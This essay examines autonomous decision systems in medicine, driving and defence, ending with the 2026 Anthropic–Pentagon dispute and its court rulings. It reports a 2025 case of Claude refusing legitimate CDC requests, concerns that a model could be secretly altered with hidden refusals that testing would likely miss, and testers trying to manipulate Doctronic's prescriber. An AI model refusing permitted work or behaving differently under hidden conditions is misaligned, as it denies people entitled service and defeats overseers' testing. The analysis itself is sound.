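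Performance varied widely with the test conditions and the definition of failure. An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test, and the miss rate was about four times as high in real clinics. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes an earlier Dutch study in which the software detected 91% of cases needing referral by one grading standard and 68% by another. It detected only 62% to 64% of the cases that threatened sight. In another field study, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, accuracy fell when the researchers counted patients with missing or unusable images. Those patients weren't misdiagnosed, but they still need to see someone else.

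The software also checks for only one disease. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 participants may have had glaucoma, which the software did not flag but an eye doctor might have noticed.

### Signing off normal X-rays

In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. If it finds a possible abnormality, a radiologist reports the X-ray instead. European medical device law requires evidence of safety and performance but sets no maximum error rate for such software, so the developer and an independent certification body judge what is good enough.

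In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on 1,529 old X-rays from Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones. But of the 130 X-rays it would have signed off by itself, 10 were abnormal, one of them critically, which is a failure rate of 7.7%. Nearly three-quarters of the X-rays in the sample were abnormal, so the rate should be lower in a clinic where most patients are healthy. The software would have decided less than a tenth of the cases, so it would have saved the radiologists little work.

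Many radiologists oppose going further. In *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, the neuroradiologist Rishi Seth argues that removing the physician moves the risk to patients. He writes that software vendors disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis, so it is unclear who is responsible for a missed finding. He adds that a radiologist interprets an image in light of the patient's history and earlier scans, whereas most radiology software looks for one finding on one type of scan. Seth works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and so has an interest in their keeping their jobs.

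The error rates in the Danish test don't support Seth. The hospitals' own radiology reports identified only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays, although radiologists may have deliberately left out some minor or long-standing changes. But Seth is right that patients bear the remaining risk. A diabetic whose retinopathy the software misses should be screened again in a year, while someone with a cough and a "normal" chest X-ray may not have another X-ray until a tumour has grown.

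### Driverless taxis

Waymo carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Before releasing a version of its software, the company prepares a safety case, which sets out why the car poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo explains on its safety page that it checks this judgement after release by comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers, but that the comparison doesn't establish what is safe enough.

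Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, driven through June 2026, and reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone.

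These percentages imply three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for luck, the 95% upper limit is about eight, less than a seventh of the human figure. Waymo has therefore done much better than the average driver on serious crashes, provided the human benchmark is right and no serious crash is missing. Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time.

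The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. At the American average of one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over the same distance. RAND estimates that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, and Waymo's mileage is still slightly below that. Waymo also accumulated those miles with successive versions of its software.

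Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Beating the average human driver on this benchmark doesn't show that a car meets the British "careful and competent" standard. Waymo also compares its software with an alert, sober driver before release, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while alert and sober.

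Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers because an estimated 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than this adjusted rate. Without the adjustment, the difference would be about 74%, which is still large.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, supports the overall finding. It counted only collisions to which police would normally respond. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes. Streetsblog suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police may explain the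 low figure.

Streetsblog also points out that crash statistics leave out cars that block emergency vehicles, pass school buses or park in bike lanes. Waymos also spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars, which adds traffic. The empty driving has little effect on the injury comparison, however. If empty trips raised the mileage needed for the same journeys by 15%, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile would become a 79% reduction per journey.

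### The end of Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permission to operate without drivers in California after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

According to the recall notice Cruise filed with the federal road-safety regulator, the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, having found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors later shut the service down.

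Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, but in this case a person was under the car, and pulling over injured them further. A refund model can leave a doubtful request for a clerk, but a moving car has to act before a person can decide, and either stopping or pulling over can be wrong. A low average crash rate gives little warning of such a fault, because people rarely end up under a self-driving car.

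### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's agreement with the company Doctronic lets a system based on a language model renew prescriptions. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. State and federal law don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

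The system gains independence in stages. In phase 1, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In phase 2, the system can send renewals directly to the pharmacist, and the company will check 10% of cases. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the company can propose benchmarks, but the state must approve them. The office has also tightened the conditions for entering phase 2, from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of drugs, and must now approve the move.

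Even 250 correct renewals in a row would show only that the failure rate for that group is below about 1.2%. Checking 250 renewals would reveal a common fault, but probably not a dangerous interaction that affects one patient in 1,000. A 10% sample in phase 2 would miss nine in ten of the remaining errors, unless a patient or pharmacist reported them.

The evidence before the pilot came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Doctronic compared its system with clinicians on 500 urgent-care cases and reported that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% (*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Becker's Hospital Review). The diagnoses matched in only four out of five cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas the decision to renew a prescription depends on how the patient has done on the drug over months or years.

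Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's first results, which cover five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first physician wanted more information instead, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

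The 97% figure comes from a lenient count. A second physician could approve a renewal that the first had rejected, but no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved. If every disagreement counts as a failure, the failure rate is 9% instead of 3%. Neither figure is a true error rate, because physicians can disagree about a safe renewal or approve a dangerous one. They also based their reviews on information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it hadn't asked about. All of them worked for Doctronic, though the state has commissioned an independent review.

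The state's own assessment is favourable. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, said that the disagreements generally carried mild risk and that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits yet, and said that outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system.

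In a letter of April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The American College of Physicians objected that a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. An automated interview can ask about known warning signs, but a doctor who knows the patient may notice signs the interview doesn't cover. The state has since set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the programme.

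Seven months after launch, Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot was still in phase 1, and a physician had to approve every renewal. The system was therefore decision support, although both its supporters and critics describe it as autonomous prescribing. The state gives the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026, and continuing it requires a new decision.

Utah has extended the approach from renewals to first prescriptions. Nolla Health began a one-year pilot this autumn in which software prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild or moderate acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The software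 can only choose among treatments that physicians have approved in advance, so the harm it can do is limited to that of an unsuitable acne treatment or a missed diagnosis.

### What the handovers have in common

| System | Task | Can errors be undone? | What happens to cases it can't decide | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | One eye disease, from standard photographs | Often, at the next yearly check | Staff refer the patient elsewhere; 4% had inadequate images in the trial | Detection above the goal in a trial, but not proved to exceed it |
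| ChestLink | Recognizing normal chest X-rays | Only if another test finds the problem in time | A radiologist reads them, over 90% in the Danish test | Developer's evidence, assessed by a certification body |
| Waymo | Driving in certain cities | Not if someone is badly hurt | The car stops or pulls over | The company's own safety case |
| Cruise | Driving in certain cities | Not if someone is badly hurt | The car stopped or pulled over, which caused harm in 2023 | Mainly the company's own assessment |
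| Doctronic | Renewing about 190 drugs | Often, since a renewal lasts at most 90 days | A physician decides, 28% of cases so far | A company study of a different task |

Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. But among these cases, the driverless cars could do the most irreversible harm, and they had no numerical limit to meet in advance. IDx-DR had the clearest limit, although its errors are often recoverable.

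This is partly because a few hundred patients are enough to measure a miss rate of about 15%, while deaths on the road are too rare to measure before a fleet is in use. Waymo's good record on serious crashes is evidence that its judgement was sound, but its passengers and other road users took the risk before that evidence existed. Cruise failed while operating in the same city under the same state rules.

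The medical systems also leave many of the hardest decisions to people. Chow's rule hands over a case based on its estimated chance of error, but these systems mostly exclude broad categories, such as severe acne or controlled drugs. These exclusions protect patients even when the software would have given a wrong answer with high confidence in an excluded case.

### What this implies for general-purpose models

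These cases weaken the strongest version of the argument for a stricter threshold. IDx-DR missed about one case in eight, but it was still reasonable to let it decide alone, because a missed patient could often return in a year and many patients would otherwise have had no examination. A language model might be acceptable on a narrow task even below 99% reliability, if its errors are mild and the alternative is no service.

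However, the developer has to keep the task narrow. Doctronic and Nolla restrict which patients their systems can treat and which drugs they can prescribe. As with the refund shop's $500 limit, the developer then only has to test the permitted use, even if the underlying model can do other things.

The success of these systems doesn't show that a general-purpose model is ready to decide whatever its users ask, because the evidence for each system is narrow. The IDx-DR trial covered one disease, and Waymo's mileage covers certain streets. An assistant that answers legal, medical and financial questions would need separate evidence for each subject. Pan and colleagues classify the Air Canada chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares as partly a failure of provenance, meaning the connection between an answer and its source. Good performance on other questions would not have prevented that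 error.

The successful cases are also a biased sample. Developers chose tasks that suited automation, and regulators excluded the patients and drugs they considered most dangerous. Utah had about 40 more proposals to evaluate when it briefed its medical board, and Doctronic's results don't show how many of them would work.

General-purpose models are also easier to deceive deliberately than IDx-DR, which examines photographs and can't be persuaded to overlook damage in them. Becker's reports a concern that people with addictions could manipulate an automated prescriber, which is one reason Utah's exclusion of controlled substances matters. A developer can't as easily remove the dangerous options from a general-purpose assistant with access to email, payments and files, because that would also remove much of what makes it useful.

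## Whether reliability is enough, and who sets the threshold

All four premises of the argument concern failure rates and the evidence for them, which suggests that a system may decide once it has been shown to fail rarely enough. Many people reject this for some decisions because they think a person must make the decision, or answer for it, however accurate the system is. Even where reliability is enough, someone has to choose the tolerable failure rate. A 2026 dispute between the US military and one of its AI suppliers showed how contested that choice can be.

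### Who answers for a mistake

When a clerk wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can ask her why and her manager can correct her. If a model makes the same mistake, nobody can discipline it. The developer who trained it, the shop that installed it and the employee who set its limits all contributed, and each can blame the others. A lower failure rate makes such cases rarer but doesn't settle who is responsible for them. A retailer that decides 10 million requests a year with a 0.01% failure rate still makes 1,000 wrong decisions.

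Many organizations respond by having a person sign off. According to a column in The Straits Times, Amazon has told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The column warns that the approver may end up in a "moral crumple zone", a term used by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. In a 2019 paper, she argued that a person in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, whether or not anyone intended this.

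In the experiments on over-reliance, the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages missed most of the errors. A doctor who did the same would send those errors under her own name. Blaming her would be unfair, because most of her colleagues would have missed them too, and it would leave in place the workload and software that led her to miss them. A fairer rule would hold her responsible only for errors that a competent doctor could have caught in the time she had.

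One reply is that the law can hold the operator or the maker responsible instead. A tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong advice, though no employee had given it, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits without having to find a driver at fault. A company that pays for its system's errors also has a reason to reduce them.

This works less well when suppliers use contracts to pass the liability on, as Seth claims radiology vendors do, or when the victims have no practical way to sue, which is common in war. After a serious mistake, people may want an explanation as well as money, and the company may not know why its model failed.

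### Decisions owed by a person

A different objection is that people are entitled to have a human make certain decisions about them. On this view, a judge who lets software choose a prison sentence wrongs the defendant even if the sentence is right, because nobody listened to the defendant's case and took responsibility for the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, partly reflects this idea. It makes no exception for accuracy, so a lender can't avoid the rule by proving that its model is right 99.9% of the time.

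Human Rights Watch (2023) criticizes American policy on autonomous weapons and calls human judgment essential for complying with the laws of war. That is at least partly a claim about reliability, so it could in principle turn out to be false if machines became good enough. But no test result could resolve the objection that a machine should never choose to kill a person, however reliable it is.

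The main reply is that a worse human decision wrongs people too. If clerks working alone get 10% of requests wrong and the model gets 5% wrong, insisting on clerks means 50 more wrong answers per 1,000 requests. A right to see an eye doctor does little for diabetics who never get an appointment. The reply is strong where people mainly want the correct result, as with an eye test, but weaker where they are also owed a chance to be heard, as in a child custody dispute.

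A common compromise is to let the machine decide and let anyone who objects appeal to a person. Suppose the refund model wrongly refuses 20 requests in 1,000 and wrongly pays 30. Appeals can correct at most the 20 refusals, since nobody appeals against a refund they shouldn't have received. Appeals also work only if the victim knows about the decision and the harm can be undone. Someone killed by a weapon by mistake can't appeal, so any human judgment owed to that person has to come before the attack.

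### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

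In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei called frontier systems "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He argued separately that without oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to show the critical judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need don't exist yet. Better models could resolve the reliability objection, but the oversight objection also requires someone to build those guardrails. He wrote that the Department had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.

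He objects to mass surveillance for a mostly different reason. He considers it incompatible with democratic values because AI can combine scattered, harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would make this problem worse because it would combine the records better.

Amodei's statement gives neither a failure rate for Claude in a weapon nor a rate he would accept. The fourth premise doesn't require him to, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. But without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Claude's failure rate is ten times too high or a million times too high.

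Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had met Amodei two days earlier. According to an undisputed account in the court's order, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and in early March he formally did so under two laws.

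### Two meanings of reliability

Anthropic was worried that a weapon would attack the wrong target, while the Department was worried that one wouldn't attack when ordered to. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo justifying the designation that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, similarly argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on.

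A ship's missile defence can fail by firing on a friendly aircraft or by letting a missile through, and reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. Suppose the system fires on one friendly aircraft in 1,000 and lets through one missile in 100. If the crew raises the level of certainty required before firing, it might fire on one friendly aircraft in 10,000 but let through one missile in 20. Neither setting is more reliable in both senses. The better choice depends on how many missiles and aircraft the ship will meet and how many people each mistake would kill.

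However, a known restriction is easier to manage than a fault because a commander can plan to use something else. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's two bans were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them on the version of Claude made for national security users, and it couldn't see what those users typed. It also couldn't change a model or shut it down once the Department had it.

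The government's briefs repeatedly cited one case in which Claude refused legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected bad faith.

The Department's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. Testing might well miss such a change. If a hidden refusal appeared in one situation in 10,000, a thousand random tests would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. But the same risk applies to any supplier's model, and the Department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

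Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, saying its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a ban. If so, the arrangement would have been unworkable in combat, whatever the reasons for the ban. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei's position that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

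### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's reissue of Directive 3000.09, permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole category, such as all tanks of one model.

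Under the directive, both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate levels". The directive also doesn't require anyone to approve each target, so a commander might satisfy it by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

The directive requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops can use it. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, it needs a new review.

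Some weapons are exempt from these senior reviews, including supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect ships or bases with people on them. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael, responsible for overseeing the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". He is also one of the three officials who approve development. Michael was therefore negotiating for unrestricted use of Claude while in charge of the standards that a weapon using it would have to meet. This doesn't mean he would set them too low, but he had a strong interest in the outcome.

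The directive's definition of failure covers both sides' concerns. A weapon fails if it can't perform as intended, and the military must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving its objectives. Under the definition, reducing unintended attacks doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. A model that refused every order would therefore fail, even though it would never hit the wrong target.

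The directive's rule on the burden of proof is largely consistent with Anthropic's position, since it requires the people who want to field a weapon to show that it works. The disagreement was about whether a supplier may also withhold its product because it thinks the evidence is inadequate.

The Department's ethical principles, which the directive includes, make its personnel responsible for how they develop and use AI. This only partly answers the accountability objection. If an autonomous weapon hits a school, the officer who switched it on may have had little control over the choice of target, and the officials who approved the weapon may have done so years earlier and thousands of miles away.

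### Two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the designation before her violated the law Hegseth had used, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She described Anthropic's doubts about Claude's reliability as the company's belief and did not rule on whether they were justified. She accepted that the Department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

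On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that under this law a supply chain risk depends on what the company does, not on why it does it. It also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, which concerned a different law.

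The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would add more. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The Department uses "reliability" to mean that a model won't fail in this way. Neither court decided how often Claude would choose the wrong target, or what error rate would be too high.

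At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those concerns are at least as good a reason not to let such a model choose targets as they are to distrust its supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The law mentions suppliers who "otherwise manipulate" a product, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took this to include arranging, operating or controlling it. On that reading, a supplier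 could count as a risk for designing safety limits into its own product.

The government opposed the request for rehearing on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had appeared by early December.

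The two sides still describe the dispute differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said in a television interview on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would be far wider than the two bans in Lin's order. Amodei's February statement had also called partially autonomous weapons vital.

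### Who is in a position to judge

Whoever sets a threshold for a weapon must judge how many wrongful deaths are tolerable and measure how often the weapon would cause them. An elected government has a much better claim than a company to make that judgment. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, and Amodei told the Department in January that the company's proposals came from this knowledge and not from second-guessing military operations. But the Department knows the conditions of use and runs its own tests on each new Claude model.

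A use can be legal and still be beyond what a model can do reliably, so permitting "all lawful uses" doesn't ensure that the model is reliable enough for each one. In medicine, the FDA, an outside regulator, had to authorize IDx-DR before its maker could sell it to clinics. The Department buys and uses weapons and also writes the safety rules for them, so nobody outside it has to agree that a weapon's failure rate is low enough.

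A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for an outside regulator. It covers only that supplier's models, and the Department can buy from a less cautious competitor, so the least demanding supplier in effect sets the limit. By refusing, a supplier can still warn the buyer about weaknesses that the buyer's own tests have missed. But suppliers will be less willing to do this if they expect to lose government business for it.
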